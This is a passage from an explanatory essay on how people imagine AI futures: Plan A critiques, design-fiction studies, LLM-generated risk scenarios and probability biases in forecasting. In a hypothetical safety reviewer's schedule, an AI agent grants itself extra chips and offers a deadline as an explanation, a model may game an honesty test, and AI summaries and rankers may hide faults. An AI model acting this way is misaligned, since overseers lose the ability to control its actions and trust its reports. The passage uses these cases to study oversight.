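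Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to the power the plan gives governments. He fears that officials who can monitor data centres and shut most of them down will abuse these powers, and he prefers trial and error to a grand plan. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the plan creates no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and outsiders could check the evidence behind any ban. The response adds that an American president can already commandeer a company or block its exports, and that ten extra years would leave far more room for trial and error than a race would. It is right that Krier overstates how centralised the plan is. But it also predicts that the public will see what regulators are doing and why, in China as well as the United States. When Krier asks whether the plan's proponents know how the Chinese state works, the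 response defends China's motives for signing without answering the question.

Tom Davidson raises a more technical objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He points out that the plan holds back software while the stock of chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. *Plan A* itself estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks (5² = 25 times faster), and in 2040 it could take less than a day (5⁴ = 625 times faster).

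The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, within easy reach of the rival's forces. If the deal breaks down, each side destroys its chips before the other can seize them. Davidson replies that the fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would here deter a country from punishing a rival it caught cheating. Destroying the rival's data centres would cost the country its own, so it would hold back and the cheat would win. To prevent a quick recovery, both sides would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

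Davidson would start by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly, partly because governments could add chips later but would struggle to remove them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the concern is real and the alternative might be good. The case for more chips is that enlarging a familiar kind of AI is less risky than inventing a new kind, and that plentiful computing power would make it practical to use a safe method even if it were ten times less efficient.

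The authors have also played about ten tabletop exercises that start after the two governments have informally agreed to something like Plan A. These went better on average than the roughly 90 that started from a race. In about two of the Plan A exercises, though, governments restricted computing power without opening up the research, and learned little about alignment. A new administration then let the companies race to disaster. The exercises don't test whether the governments would agree, because the organisers assumed they had.

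People who do not expect superintelligence soon have little reason to accept any of this, and Mowshowitz agrees that they should oppose the plan. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure which side is right. He suggests agreeing in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make both sides more open to a slowdown. These triggers would be signposts tied to a policy. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have crossed many earlier red lines.

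Even sympathetic readers struggled to tell which parts of the story the authors wanted and which they only expected. For example, foreigners in the story receive a smaller dividend than Americans. Kokotajlo explained that this was a prediction, and that in the long run the payments should be equal. The authors published a supplement to separate the two, and they admit they could have been clearer. The problem is serious in a document meant to guide policy, because a minister might copy the unequal dividend as a recommendation when it was only a prediction that Americans would act selfishly.

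### Two pathways without a race to superintelligence

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, commissioned two shorter visions of 2035 under the name AI Pathways. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts and taking several rounds of comments. They presented both as plausible under certain conditions and did not favor either.

In the Tool AI pathway, people build powerful systems that assist them but have little ability to act alone, and so get many of the benefits that others expect from AGI. In the d/acc ("decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration") pathway, many separate groups develop technologies that protect people, such as community power supplies that keep working when the grid fails. The pathways also include some drawbacks, such as rich communities being able to afford several days of back-up power while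 poor ones remain exposed to outages.

Each pathway depends on an assumption about competition. If one law firm uses AI tools under a lawyer's direction and another lets an AI agent handle whole cases at a tenth of the cost, the first will lose clients unless the agent makes expensive mistakes or the law forbids its use. The Tool AI pathway therefore works only if tools remain about as profitable as agents, or if governments limit agents in every country that matters. Coding agents had already spread quickly by early 2026, which makes the first condition harder to believe. The second would require some of the same international enforcement as Plan A. One of the pathway's creators described Tool AI as an interim arrangement that would give society time to prepare for AGI, so the limits would need to hold only for some years.

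For d/acc to work, small groups have to survive against large companies that can buy more chips, and defences have to improve at least as fast as methods of attack. In the d/acc pathway, local energy projects earn money from services to the main grid, which solves part of the first problem. That does not help against a company or government that reaches superintelligence first. Mowshowitz accepts that defensive technology is worth building whatever happens, but considers it far too little in that case. The Foresight Institute invited forecasts on milestones from both pathways, with $5,000 in prizes for the best comments, so some of these assumptions will be tested.

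### Why people agree more easily about disasters

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that hopeful scenarios are worth writing even when preventing catastrophe seems more urgent, because planners cannot reason backwards from "no catastrophe", which describes too many different worlds. A world could also avoid every obvious disaster and still be far worse than it might have been. Some people also find that thinking only about catastrophe leaves them unable to act.

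Nearly everyone counts extinction and mass suffering as disasters, but people disagree deeply about what a good life is. The essay groups existing visions of desirable AI futures into five overlapping clusters. In the first, abundance makes cooperation more attractive than conflict. In the second, communities live by different values and everyone is guaranteed the right to leave. In the third, people postpone permanent choices until they understand more. In the fourth, people and AI divide the universe's resources, and in the fifth, AI works out what people would want on reflection. Some of these visions describe a particular end state, while others describe only the conditions under which people could keep choosing.

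Describing only the conditions avoids some disagreement but not all of it. A right to leave protects nobody unless someone can enforce it against powerful AI, and nobody can leave that enforcer's reach. Most visions, according to the essay, also skip the transition, when AI is already powerful but the institutions to manage it are unfinished. Plan A is unusual in describing that period in detail. Its ending, in which people hand over control to AI and settle the stars, upset many readers. Kokotajlo has half regretted including it, but hopes that readers who dislike it will work out what they would prefer.

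### Who does the imagining?

Few people have had the time, money and technical knowledge to write futures like these, and most of the writers already took AGI seriously. Krier thinks Plan A reflects the "monoculture" of one community of AI safety researchers. Other critics extend this complaint to companies like Krier's employer. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the pursuit of AGI grew out of a few related ideologies popular with wealthy technologists, who present their own goal as a benefit to all humanity. They urged researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead, which is close to the Tool AI pathway.

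If people believe that AGI is inevitable, they will argue about when and how it arrives rather than whether to build it. Axios summarised Plan A in these terms, reporting that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down. Plan A is less fatalistic than that. It treats a shutdown as a serious option, and its pause can continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. Still, it covers only the options its writers chose to include. Csaba Tóth, a reader who admired the scenario, noticed that the US government does not take over the AI companies in any of the branches, although angry voters might well demand it.

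A related charge is that stories about extinction draw attention and money away from harm that AI already does. When thousands of people signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, Gebru and three colleagues responded that its signatories were worrying about imaginary minds while companies exploited workers and took people's data. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested part of this charge in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public concern but weaker evidence about ministers' priorities, because ministers have limited staff and time and may have to choose which risks to address.

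People who write long-range risk scenarios usually reply that many of the same measures help with both present harms and long-range risks. For example, the legal protections that Kokotajlo wants governments to introduce now could help whistleblowers expose a biased hiring system as well as a dangerous research project. This reply works for rules about openness but less well for spending, since a billion dollars spent on monitoring chips does nothing for a worker wrongly fired by an algorithm.

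In *AI 2027* and Plan A, AI advances along a single path from coder to superintelligence, and countries differ mainly in how far along they are. Some Indigenous technologists reject both the structure and the priorities of this kind of story. In 2019, Indigenous participants from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific met in Honolulu to discuss AI. The position paper that followed did not offer a single Indigenous view of it. The participants started from particular places and from people's obligations to one another, and asked what relationships a community should have with the systems it makes. They wrote stories and guidelines, and built a prototype app that names objects in Hawaiian.

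Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of what such a starting point can lead to. It wanted computers to understand the Māori language, so it asked speakers for recordings and in 2018 collected about 300 hours in ten days. It kept control of the data, under a licence based on guardianship, instead of giving it to a large technology company. A backcast from "our grandchildren speak the language" would lead to a first decision about who holds the recordings, which would probably never come up in a backcast from "superintelligence arrives safely in 2040".

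People who write risk scenarios can fairly answer that a superintelligence built in California or Beijing would affect Māori speakers whatever future they had chosen for themselves. If so, those speakers have as strong a claim as anyone to a say in how it is built. In Plan A, most countries join the US–China regime as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth.

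## How do user journeys and prototypes explore AI that does not exist yet?

Plan A covers more than a decade and the whole world, so most people appear in it only as voters or dividend recipients. User journeys and prototypes put one such person in front of an AI system that does not exist yet.

### From an assumed ability to a discussion

The designer starts by assuming that an AI agent has some ability, such as acting without waiting for instructions. They then choose a person who would use the agent, a setting, and a sequence of steps in which somebody gets stuck or has to make a choice. They turn the story into an artefact that is easy to share, such as a card, a form or a film. People who might one day be in that situation then discuss the story.

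Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025) went through all these stages in *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* to find out how designers would want to work with AI agents. They imagined an agent named Idy that could follow a team's work and step in without being asked. The team was designing a hiking trail app for a client named Steve. Its members were Ollie, an organised lead designer; Sandra, who loses track of her saved pictures; and Dave, a junior who loves sketching.

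The researchers drew the project as a storyboard and wrote questions for its frames, such as "What could Idy do?" They also invented possible answers, some deliberately exaggerated. In one, Sandra says an idea out loud while cooking breakfast, and Idy turns it into pictures before the team meets. In another, Dave takes a break, and Idy locks the team out of its design software for a day.

The artefact was a deck of 21 cards. Many had a scene on the front, a question on the back and a flap that hid the researchers' own answer. Ten participants thought aloud as they went through the deck in individual sessions of about 54 minutes. They had to answer each question before lifting the flap, which made them less likely to build on the researchers' idea instead of their own.

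The participants wanted Idy to write up meetings, file pictures, remember what a designer had already looked at, offer counter-examples and supply rough ideas. One suggested that it sometimes misfile things so that designers would stumble on unexpected connections. The participants wanted people to keep the creative decisions. On the breakfast card, Dylan (a pseudonym) objected to Idy carrying out Sandra's idea without her. On the lock-out card, Julia said she would welcome interruptions while playing with ideas but not while working towards a specific goal.

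These answers are a good list of conditions a design agent might have to meet, but weak evidence of what designers generally want. All ten participants worked in Britain, seven had research jobs, and one managed communications projects. Eight reported a positive attitude to AI. Dylan, the only one with a negative attitude, made four of the eight remarks the paper quotes on keeping humans in charge. The question "What could Idy do?" also implies that Idy should do something.

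### A safety reviewer's Monday

A designer can usually see when an agent has produced a bad picture, but a safety reviewer may not be able to tell when an AI researcher has done something wrong. It therefore helps to write down exactly what the reviewer relies on at each step.

The invented user journey below returns to the safety researcher who has 400 weekend experiments to approve and time to read only ten reports. AI agents do most of the research at her lab, and the results will go into a training run that starts at 5 p.m.

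| Time | What she sees | What she decides | What she cannot check | A question that evidence could answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A one-page summary of the weekend by an AI agent | To start from the summary and skip the raw logs | Whether it leaves out something important | When people compare such summaries with the full logs, how often is a serious problem missing? |
| 9:30 | A list of the experiments, which another AI system has ranked by risk | To read the top ten | Whether a dangerous experiment has a low score | If testers plant known faults, how many reach the top ten? |
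| 11:00 | A report that a new training method makes models more honest | To accept the result | Whether the model is more honest or has learned to recognise the test | Does the improvement hold on tests that the agents have never seen? |
| 13:00 | A log in which an agent gave itself extra chips, and its explanation that it had a deadline to meet | To accept the explanation and make a note | Whether this was the real cause | When testers know the cause, how often do agents report it correctly? |
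| 15:00 | An AI reviewer's agreement with all ten of her judgements | To count this as a second opinion | Whether the reviewer and the ranking system have the same blind spots | Do the two systems miss the same planted faults? |
| 16:30 | An approval form with 390 boxes already ticked | To sign | What would happen if she refused | How often have reviewers stopped a run, and what did managers do next? |

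The 9:30 step shows how much can depend on one hidden assumption, in this case that the risk scores work. Suppose four of the 400 experiments have a serious fault. If the scores are worthless, her ten reports are no better than a random sample, and the chance that they include at least one of the four is about 10%. If each faulty experiment instead has a 75% chance of reaching the top ten, independently of the others, that chance rises to over 99% (1 − 0.25⁴). She cannot tell from her desk whether her morning's reading is close to useless or very valuable. The laboratory could find out by planting faults and checking whether the scores flag them, although an agent deliberately hiding a fault might hide it better than the testers did.

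Reading ten reports at random would give her some evidence that did not depend on the ranking system, but it would not solve the problem. If a quarter of the 400 reports were faulty, ten random ones would still all be sound about 5% of the time.

The 16:30 step raises a management question that a technical review of the AI systems would probably miss. If no reviewer has ever stopped a run, the signature may be a formality, however good the ranking is. A designer could print the form, give it to real reviewers half an hour before the deadline, and ask what they would need to know before signing. Their answers might lead to a later deadline or a form with empty boxes.

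The journey does not show that any laboratory works like this or ever will. It also assumes that agents can do most of the research but people still have reasons to distrust them. If researchers found a reliable way to verify an agent's work, most of the fourth column would disappear.

### Workers and managers imagine an AI boss

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues wrote their story in advance, but in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked participants to write the stories. The subject was the manager clone, an AI system that learns from a manager's messages and decisions and then attends meetings, answers staff or approves requests in the manager's name. Early versions already exist. For example, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, presented an AI avatar of himself in 2021.

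The researchers ran six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers. Each person first described three to five real occasions when a manager's presence or absence had made a difference. They imagined a clone in the manager's place, chose one case, and spent 15 minutes writing a story about it. The others then responded as if they worked in that story, and the group finally discussed which duties a clone could take over.

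Participants saw four uses for clones: standing in for absent managers, passing on information, handling routine approvals, and giving more people a manager's advice. One marketing manager wrote a scenario in which a family emergency clashed with an important meeting, so she sent her avatar with a list of talking points. Others worried about who would take the blame for a clone's mistakes. Workers also feared losing weekly updates and casual chats, which give them a chance to impress the person who decides on promotions.

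The workshops were most informative when managers and workers disagreed about the same task. A company vice-president thought a clone could completely take over inducting new staff because the work was repetitive. A worker with less than two years' experience thought new employees most needed a real person during induction. An engineer who asked only managers which tasks to automate would have put induction near the top of the list.

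In some stories, people also used the technology against those it was meant to serve. In one manager's story, he loses his position after staff question his clone while he is away and uncover a series of mistakes. Several workers liked the idea of a clone that remembers what the boss said last week. Product teams test whether a system does its intended job, so they could easily overlook a use like this.

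All but two of the 23 participants were under 35, and managers and workers sat in the same room. The researchers rotated the speaking order and encouraged workers to challenge managers. They report that participants still found it hard to imagine alternatives to the usual hierarchy, and suggest holding some sessions for workers only. They treated the exaggerations in the stories as clues to what people cared about, not as predictions.

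### Props, exhibitions and sketches

Much speculative design takes place outside research, where the designers may have a client to please or an idea to promote. Near Future Laboratory, the studio behind the 2009 essay on design fiction, offers to make small working prototypes of everyday life with AI, along with props such as receipts, newspaper clippings and the contents of a lost wallet. These props can raise questions that a policy paper might not. For example, a receipt with a charge for "human service" may lead a reader to ask who can still afford to talk to a person. The studio also wants its artefacts to spread online and to make a democratic AI future feel more real than an authoritarian one. That is a reasonable aim for a campaign, but artefacts made to persuade people are poorly suited to finding out what they already think.

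Large companies do similar work in private. In Google's *Rehearsing the Future*, members of the company's speculative design teams describe looking five, ten or even 15 years ahead. Golden Krishna, a head of design strategy, compares the results to a menu of possible futures the company can choose from. Many of the teams build prototypes and hold regular "reality check-ins" with engineers, who judge whether an idea is plausible. They expect most of their ideas to go no further, and Krishna says the team would not be doing its job if everything got made.

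The check-ins keep the work close to what engineers believe they can build, but they cannot say whether anyone should want it. Alison Lentz, who led strategy for another of the teams, says nobody should design someone else's future without involving them. The teams often measure success by how much an idea influences other people's thinking, but that influence may take years and is hard for outsiders to verify.

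For Google DeepMind's public exhibition *Model Machines*, design students at Central Saint Martins, an art college in London, had nine weeks to research an AI concept and build a prototype that visitors could experience. They produced an AI companion for the menopause, a translator between trees and people, and a confessional booth with an AI inside. These are very different from the chatbots and robots in most AI stories, which supports the company's view that outsiders imagine different things from engineers. The company also says the exhibition gave industry leaders and the public a new way to talk about preparing for AGI, but it does not report what they said or whether anyone's views changed.

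*Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series that the research group Forethought helped produce, uses hand-drawn screens to promote tools that its writers hope people will build. One tool would flag persuasive but misleading sentences as people read. Another would track how reliable a speaker had been on a topic and attach a warning to those with bad records. The series also sketches instant forecasts, "scenario planning on tap", and systems that check whether parties are keeping an agreement without exposing their secrets. The writers expect some of the real technologies to look quite different.

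A sketch of a screen shows what a tool would do when it works. A user journey could also include a politician who gets a health warning by mistake a week before an election, and raise the question of who hears the appeal. Sketches made to recruit builders can leave out the risks, as can the film prototypes that Kirby described.

### How often do non-experts hold the pen?

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers use such methods. The review covers 59 full papers that used scenarios to explore the effects of a new technology, selected from 555 records in the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library dated January 2015 to January 2025. AI was the main subject of 21 papers, and 20 of those were from 2022 or later.

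They sorted the papers by main purpose. In 22, researchers wanted to learn what people needed or valued. In 12, they wanted to help marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures. In ten, they wanted to provoke ethical reflection, in another ten to anticipate threats, and in five to explore how people saw a novel technology.

Barnett and colleagues also graded how much power the participants had. They counted people as experts if they had a professional background in the technology or in the field where it would be used.

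| Level | What participants could do | Papers | Who wrote the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rate or comment on finished options | 21 | Experts in 19, a mixed group in 2 |
| Include | Change options that the researchers had created | 13 | Experts in 3, non-experts in 2, a mixed group in 6, language models in 2 |
| Collaborate | Help create the scenarios, with less power than the researchers | 17 | Experts in 5, non-experts in 5, a mixed group in 7 |
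| Own | Design everything and decide the outcome | 5 | Non-experts in all 5 |
| No participation | Nothing | 3 | The researchers |

Non-experts wrote or judged scenarios in 64% of the 59 papers but controlled the process in only five (8%). In 14 of the "consult" papers, the people who judged the scenarios had not written them, and in nine of those the judges were mainly non-experts. So at this level, experts usually wrote the scenarios and the public reacted to them. In most of the "collaborate" papers, the same people wrote and judged the scenarios.

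Researchers who wanted to learn about people's needs and values tended to use the weakest form of participation. This is a problem because people who rate a finished list can't add what it leaves out. In one of the five papers where participants had control, members of the ovaHimba, an Indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities together and discussed what green energy technology they wanted there. The walk let them start with places and problems they chose themselves.

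Control over the scenarios matters less for some purposes. For example, a team looking for security flaws in a headset may reasonably let security experts write them. The review covered only English-language papers from one library, and it did not record whether the scenarios changed any product or law.

### From what people say to what they do

Studies like these can measure what people worry about, what they value, and how they react to a story, but they cannot show whether the technology will ever exist or what people will do if it does. Participants' answers have no consequences for them. For example, a worker who finds a manager's clone insulting in a workshop may still use it every day if it approves holiday requests within a minute.

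Research on self-driving cars shows that people's answers can depend heavily on the role they are asked to imagine. When asked as citizens, people wanted cars that would save as many lives as possible in an unavoidable crash, but when asked as customers, they preferred cars that put passengers first. Both answers may be sincere, but a company that heard only one would be badly prepared.

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, describe this research and propose doing much more of it. In their "science fiction science", researchers place people in simulated futures and run controlled experiments on how they think and behave. The reason to start early is the Collingridge dilemma: people can steer a technology most easily when it is new, which is also when they know least about its effects. Rahwan and colleagues ask readers to imagine that psychologists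 had tested a mock-up of social media before it existed and noticed that it led people to compare themselves with others.

An experiment could test how manager clones affect whether workers admit mistakes. A researcher would give 400 office workers a task in which everyone makes a small mistake, then send them identical friendly messages asking how it went. Half of the messages would appear to come from the manager and half from the manager's clone. Half of each group would also be told that the company will keep a permanent record. With workers randomly assigned to these four groups, the researcher could compare how many in each admit the mistake and separate the effect of the clone from the effect of the record. The workshops suggested that both matter, but could not measure how much.

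About a decade ago, researchers ran experiments of this kind using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. People cooperated less with well-meaning machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. AI agents that handle customer service for companies have since become common. Rahwan and colleagues believe the experiments gave society a head start, but the game results alone do not show that customers treat real agents the same way.

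The researchers acknowledge that their proposal's main weakness is that its findings can't yet be checked against real-world use, as psychologists normally do with laboratory results, because the technology doesn't exist. People also find it hard to predict their own feelings, even in familiar situations. The researchers hope that their findings will become more accurate as the technology arrives, whereas findings about existing technology tend to go out of date. They also admit that it is hard to trace the effect of such research on products, partly because companies seldom reveal how they use it.

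More data do not necessarily remove these problems. The Moral Machine, an online experiment by the same researchers, collected over 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Each was a choice between two outcomes, so a person who thought the car should ignore age and status had no direct way to say so. Workshops have an advantage because participants can reject the question. They can also raise possibilities an experimenter might never have thought to test, such as staff using a clone to investigate their manager. It would make sense to run the workshops first and then test the most important claims they produce. The project's page, *Science Fiction Science*, presents the method as a complement to expert panels and futures studies, and warns against false precision in policy debates.

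Researchers also disagree about how far ahead the method can look. Engineers grade a technology's maturity from 1, when someone has observed the basic principles, to 9, when it is in full use. Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying only technologies at about level 4 or above, because people struggle to imagine anything more remote. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (2026), Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues tested whether language models could look further ahead.

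### Scenarios by language models

Language models can write many scenarios and rewrite them whenever someone changes an assumption. Only two of the 59 papers reviewed by Barnett and colleagues used language models. In one, researchers generated many scenarios to explore how well a rule in the EU's AI Act might work, and later showed them to members of the public, who suggested their own policies.

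Olson, Qu and Schachter built a more elaborate tool at Google DeepMind, which they describe in *Work Futures*. The user first places a marker on a futures cone to set the date, up to 2050, and how far the scenario may depart from existing research. The user then picks a region, an industry and a type of device, and sets three sliders for how transformative AI is, how much governments intervene, and how hard AI is to adopt.

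A language model turns these choices into three to five research questions and searches a library of more than 390 papers, policies and interviews. It uses what it finds to write a scenario with invented laws and to create six fictional workers whom the user can interview by voice. The designers instruct it to vary the workers' age, background and skills, and to include at least one who belongs to a counter-cultural movement. Users can look up the sources behind each scenario.

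The cautious setting of the cone in *Work Futures* produces a future that stays close to the published research but is not necessarily likely, so this cone differs from those that sort futures into probable, plausible and possible. The tool avoids science-fiction clichés and makes its pictures look like news photographs, so a well-supported future and a wild guess may look equally real. An interview with a nurse from 2045 can feel like testimony, although the model makes up her answers from a profile it also wrote. The only evaluation Olson and colleagues report is favourable feedback from coworkers inside the company.

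Fröhling and colleagues provide much better evidence on quality. They used a Futures Wheel, in which people write a development in the middle of a page, ask what would happen next, and then ask the same of each answer. Six copies of a language model, each with a different attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", completed three rounds. The subjects were a chatbot companion (level 9), an AI toy (level 7), a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative (level 5), and an app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying (level 2). The researchers ran the process 30 times for each subject, and the average run produced 27 to 47 distinct risks, depending on the subject.

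Then 170 experts judged a selection of these risks without knowing their source, and considered 93% of them systemic, meaning that the effects would spread widely through society. Seven more senior specialists put the figure at about 75%. When experts and members of the public filled in the wheel without AI, evaluators usually judged between 12% and 43% of their risks systemic, although the figure was 100% for the experts' risks from the assisted-dying app. The models kept generating risks for that app, which is at level 2, well below the limit that Rahwan and colleagues recommend.

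This is good evidence that language models can list wide-ranging risks, but not that they foresee the future better than people do. The instructions asked the models for systemic consequences, so their high score partly shows that they followed instructions. One group of experts rated the models' risks and another rated most of the human ones, which makes small differences in the scores hard to interpret. On average, evaluators rated the models' risks as at least "likely", even though the list for the griefbot included the collapse of the legal and moral frameworks that govern personal identity. These ratings have no dates or stated probabilities, so nobody can score their accuracy later.

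The prompts also affected how negative the scenarios were. In a pilot without the six attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were harmful. More benefits appeared once the researchers added optimists. If a minister reads a hundred generated scenarios and 90 end badly, that may therefore mainly reflect the prompt. The main runs used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model that newer ones have far surpassed. The number and fluency of the scenarios will have improved since, but the instructions would still affect their content.

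The seven specialists found the models' lists broad, and some liked not having to start from a blank page. But they rejected risks that were vague, that applied to any AI system, or that the technology would not plausibly cause. They added 19 risks of their own, many of which came from thinking about particular people. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the AI toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would find out. A designer could start a user journey with the toy's reply to that child.

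## Can a story show how likely a future is?

Every event a writer adds to a story makes the story as a whole less probable, but it can also make the story more convincing, because people tend to judge events they can easily picture as more likely. A long, well-made story about AI contains dozens of such events, such as a child confiding in an AI toy, and a reader may finish it convinced that something like it will happen.

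### Eight steps at 80%

The reason is the conjunction rule, one of the simplest laws of probability. Two events together cannot be more probable than either of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which A happens, so adding B can only narrow the range. The probability of a whole chain is the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, all multiplied together. Take a story with eight steps, loosely based on *AI 2027*:

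1. Companies get enough chips and electricity to train much larger models.
2. AI agents learn to do all of a laboratory's coding.
3. They also learn to choose good experiments.
4. AI research becomes many times faster.
5. A rival country steals the leading model.
6. The government starts to help run the laboratory.
7. Staff find signs that the AI is working against them.
8. Officials and managers carry on regardless.

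If a story has eight steps and each has an 80% chance given those before it, the chance that all eight happen is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time could find each of them likely, even though the whole story probably won't come true. Each step would need a probability of about 92% for the whole story to have a 50% chance.

Estimating the chance of each step given the steps before it makes a large difference. A rival might have only a 30% chance of stealing a model in general, but an 80% chance once that model can do all of a laboratory's coding. Multiplying the general figures would make the story look less likely than it is. The 17% covers only this particular chain of events. A forecast of the ending has to include every route to it, such as one in which managers ignore the same warning signs without any theft.

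### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the conjunction rule when they judge possible futures. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave its more detailed story a probability more than three times as high.

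| Who judged | Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet relations suspended | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland, and relations suspended | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |

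(The averages are geometric means, which suit very small probabilities.)

Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people finding it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. An invasion of Poland would make a diplomatic break quite likely, and the forecasters' estimates moved towards that higher probability.

The Istanbul result doesn't show that any individual forecaster broke the rule, because each person saw only one version. The mention of Poland may also have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first group had overlooked, in which case the lower estimate was the mistake. But people also break the rule when they see both versions. In another of the experiments, 115 students read about a man picked at random from a health survey. They had to say whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart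 attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the second option. When the age belonged to a different man, the error rate fell to 29%, so much of the error came from the link between age and heart attacks.

The experiments also suggest which details are most persuasive. Participants tended to judge a crime more probable when its description included a motive that explained the crime well, seemed fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted. Good scenario writers look for causes of this kind. In *AI 2027*, the theft of the model explains why the American company feels it cannot slow down, and many readers would not have thought of it.

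Stories can also mislead about failure, because a plan usually has one way to succeed and many ways to fail. If a plan has eight steps, and each has a 90% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed, the plan succeeds 43% of the time and fails 57% of the time. Yet the story of success is over four times as likely as any story of failure at one particular step, because each of those has at most a 10% chance.

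### Imagining an event

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a chain of causes. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine the result of the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference. In a second experiment, students who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict that it would reach a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of its overall record did not change.

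Repeatedly imagining a future event may make it seem more plausible. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) describe an experiment in which 30 students imagined meeting people they knew in familiar places within the next five years. The students imagined some scenes once and others four times on the same day, then rated each scene's plausibility from 1 to 5. Repetition raised the average rating from 2.27 to 2.77 for unpleasant scenes and from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant ones, but made no reliable difference to neutral ones. The repeated scenes also seemed more detailed, although the researchers had told the students not to add anything.

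Someone who reads a frightening AI story, watches the video and then discusses it with friends goes through a similar process. But the students were judging their own lives, not world events. The emotional scenes had also seemed less plausible than the neutral ones at first, and repetition only made them seem equally plausible. Some of the students may have been correcting an initial reluctance to believe in dramatic events.

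### When the possibilities add up to 158%

A set of several scenarios might seem to avoid the problem, since readers see more than one future. Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) introduced in the paper of that name, explains why a set can cause trouble of its own. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of A rather than B is:

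support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Breaking a description into its parts, or "unpacking" it, usually increases its support. Suppose a minister feels 2 units of support for "AI causes a disaster by 2040" and 8 for "it does not", and so estimates the chance of disaster at 20%. An adviser then unpacks the disaster into a cyberattack, an engineered disease, a war over chips and a loss of control. If this doubles its support to 4, the minister's estimate rises to 33% (4 ÷ 12) without any new evidence. If the adviser also unpacks the other side into stalled progress, successful treaties and better defences, and this doubles its support to 16, the estimate returns to 20%.

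Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Only one of these outcomes can happen, but the averages add up to 164%. When the researchers gave medical students only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99%. The researchers compare the effect to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the map becomes more detailed. They advise doctors to compare possibilities described at the same level of detail.

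Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent almost 20 years testing experts' predictions, found much the same with scenarios. For the book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked experts whether Canada would break up, while Quebec was debating independence. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, their probabilities for the simple question added up to 100%. Tetlock then split the question into many smaller scenarios, combining election results, referendums, economic downturns and levels of hostility. The experts' probabilities for these added up to 158% on average.

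The total was higher still, 209%, among the experts whom Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were usually better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, but here their open-mindedness seems to have made their estimates worse, because they could see some merit in every branch. Econlib (2006) adds that foxes who specialised in the subject were the worst affected, and that the exercise, which also covered Japan's economy, led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen.

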